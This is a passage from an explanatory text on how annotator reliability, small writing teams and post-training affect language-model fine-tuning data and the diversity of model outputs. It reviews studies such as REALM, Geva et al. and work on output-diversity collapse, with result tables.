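If the model assigns equal probability to all K answers, this fraction equals β_i. A label from an annotator with expertise 0.9 then has nine times the influence of a label from an annotator with expertise 0.1.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM with Flan-T5, a family of small language models from Google, on four datasets labelled by real people. The table shows accuracy for the 250-million-parameter version when each training example had only one label. The last column shows accuracy after training on correct labels.

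| Dataset | Annotators' agreement with the correct labels | Ordinary fine-tuning | REALM | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 9% to 100% | 84.7% | 92.4% | 96.3% |
| Toxic comments | 21% to 94% | 63.7% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Film reviews | 20% to 98% | 84.2% | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| Emotions | Similar for all | 62.1% | 62.5% | 70.2% |

REALM recovered 38% to 66% of the accuracy lost to bad labels in the first three datasets. Their annotator pools exaggerate a normal crowd's problems, because the researchers built each one from equal numbers of the most and least accurate annotators. REALM made almost no difference in the emotions dataset, where trained raters of similar quality had supplied the labels, because the method has little to correct when annotators are about equally reliable.

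REALM can also do better than a majority vote. When every toxic comment kept all its labels, the same model reached 73.1% with REALM and 66.6% with voting. Voting did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all the labels (70.8%), because poor annotators often outnumbered good ones.

The experiments with simulated annotators include some very harsh conditions. In one, a single annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. On questions with two possible answers, ordinary fine-tuning taught the largest model to prefer wrong answers. The model scored 26.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 76.5% when trained with REALM. With two good annotators and one bad one, the gap between the methods was only 2.6 points.

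REALM estimates how often labellers make errors, not how their styles differ. It treats an error as a random guess among K options, so it needs a fixed list of possible answers, which an essay question doesn't have. Even where the method applies, it can count a minority view as carelessness. Suppose 70% of labellers would explain how to open a locked shed and the rest would always refuse. If the developer treated this as a choice between two labels, the model would learn to predict an explanation, and REALM would give the people who refused a low expertise estimate.

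### A small team's habits become the model's

Employing fewer writers also makes a dataset more uniform, but the model may then learn to depend on their habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, on each of three language-understanding datasets written by crowd workers.

Adding the writer's identity to each example raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. It also raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, but that gain could be due to chance. Knowing who wrote a question shouldn't help anyone answer it, so the model must have been using the writers' habits. BERT could often recognise the most prolific writers from their text alone.

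Geva and colleagues then tested the model on questions by writers it had never seen. For each dataset they held out five groups of five minor contributors and compared the results with those on random test sets of the same size.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Change in accuracy with unseen writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 12.4 to 23.3 points lower |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | From 9.5 lower to 6.5 higher |
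| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | From 4.6 lower to 2.5 higher |

To check whether the unseen writers had simply written harder questions, the researchers held out each dataset's five most prolific writers one at a time, then moved between 10% and 30% of the writer's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the rest of that writer's questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few more examples shouldn't have helped so much if the questions were just harder. Accuracy on MNLI barely changed, perhaps because the dataset is much larger and depends less on a few writers.

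These workers wrote questions for a much weaker model than today's, not answers for an assistant, so the finding applies more to prompts than to answer style. An assistant's users didn't write its training prompts, and a model trained on one team's prompts may perform less well on theirs. A developer can avoid this by collecting prompts from many people and having a small team write the answers. The test prompts should also come from people who wrote none of the training data. Otherwise, as with LIMA, shared assumptions could make the model look better than it is.

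### When disagreement is information

The four annotators in Chen and colleagues' sentence task often chose different labels. Their agreement ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one pair, they judged whether "He's a bad lot" implies "He's a dishonest person". One annotator called the link uncertain because bad people can be honest or dishonest, but another reader could reasonably decide that the phrase usually implies dishonesty. Keeping only one reading would hide this difference in how English speakers interpret the phrase.

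Chen and colleagues showed that a model can learn how a particular person makes and explains decisions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B separately on each annotator's work, with hundreds of examples per person. The resulting models chose the same label as their annotator 63.8% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the best method that only put examples in the prompt.

The researchers trained the models further on pairs of explanations for the same sentences and label, so that the model learned to prefer the target annotator's explanation to a colleague's equally valid one. A model judge then matched each output to one of the four annotators, which would be correct 25% of the time by chance. Its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 32.8% in the sentence task and from 51.2% to 56.0% in a second task about paraphrases. Single outputs are therefore hard to attribute, as single human explanations were.

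The evidence comes from only four annotators in each of two English datasets, and people may be harder to tell apart in a larger pool. The study also shows that individual differences are stable, but someone who misunderstood the instructions could be just as consistent as someone with a defensible minority view. To tell the two apart, a developer has to read the explanations or ask the annotators.

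### Do the model's answers grow alike?

More uniform training data could also make a model give much the same answer every time. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often this happens by drawing ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and grouping answers whose wording overlapped enough. On 200 questions, the base version of Qwen3-14B gave an average of 9.26 distinct answers out of ten, while the assistant version gave 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group for 28.5% of the questions with the assistant version, compared with 1% with the base version.

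This comparison doesn't show which part of training was responsible, so Liu examined two other model families whose developers had released a version from each stage. Both families were trained with SFT and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Tülu 3 also had a reinforcement learning stage.

| Model family | Measure | Base | After SFT | Final model |
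|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Distinct answers out of ten | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Zephyr | Questions with a single answer | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Tülu 3 | Distinct answers out of ten | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |
| Tülu 3 | Questions with a single answer | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

Liu concludes that preference training is the main cause of the collapse to a single answer. But the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% in Zephyr is only five questions out of 200. The number of distinct answers fell about as much during SFT as during DPO, and in Tülu 3 it fell only during SFT and then mostly recovered. These figures don't rule out SFT as a cause. The answers were also very short. When the limit was raised from 40 tokens to 200 on 50 questions, the share with a single answer fell from 32% to 8%.

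*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found a much larger effect of SFT in Olmo 3, an open model family. The study compared two versions of the seven-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, measuring how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million answers by two teacher models, and the Instruct version on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained, calculated from the average change at each stage.

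| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (two teachers) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (many sources) | 62% | 39% | 34% |

Using more sources kept the answers more varied after SFT, but this advantage had disappeared by the end of training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because the Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint and its data contained different kinds of tasks. But both studies suggest that a developer who wants varied answers can't get them through SFT data alone.

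Karouzos and colleagues may have found a larger effect of SFT because they measured meaning, while Liu's main measure compared wording. In Olmo 3, the variety of wording stayed the same or grew as the variety of meaning fell. So a style guide that sets a shared layout and tone shouldn't by itself narrow the range of ideas in a dataset. Taking all the ideas from one or two writers is more likely to narrow it.

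Some of the lost variety is not worth having. Much of it was wrong answers, especially in programming. On one benchmark, less than 10% of the loss remained when the researchers counted only correct programs. On stories, the Think and Instruct versions were far more repetitive than the base model, but a model judge rated them better in more than 97% of comparisons.

Uniform answers make it less useful to ask a model several times. On school maths, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4, since its 16 answers were nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, this voting lowered every model's accuracy, because the most common answer was often the misconception. The Think model lost the most diversity on tasks such as PRISM, which covers contested topics and where its diversity fell by 78%. The diversity measure can't be used to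 tell which points of view disappeared.

### Which differences to remove

Layout and tone are the easiest things to standardise. Writing every recipe in numbered steps doesn't misinform anyone, and a user who dislikes them can usually ask for prose. A convention has to suit the task, but little is lost if all labellers follow the same one within one kind of task.

Labellers can disagree about what an assistant should do. If half of them would refuse to explain how to open the shed, a mixed dataset leaves the outcome to chance, while a uniform one makes it the same for every user. The uniform dataset is more predictable, but the labellers who happened to be on the team may have made the decision without anyone noticing that it was disputed.

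For such cases, a developer can collect several labellers' answers to the same borderline prompts before writing the guide. Where the labellers disagree, someone responsible for the product can choose a rule, record the reasons and revise it later. The rule may match none of their answers. For the shed, it could be that the assistant asks whether the shed belongs to the user.

Labellers can sometimes answer contested questions of fact or value by setting out the main positions instead of giving a single verdict. If they agree to use the same order, similar length and the same tone, their answers will share a style but still describe the disagreement.
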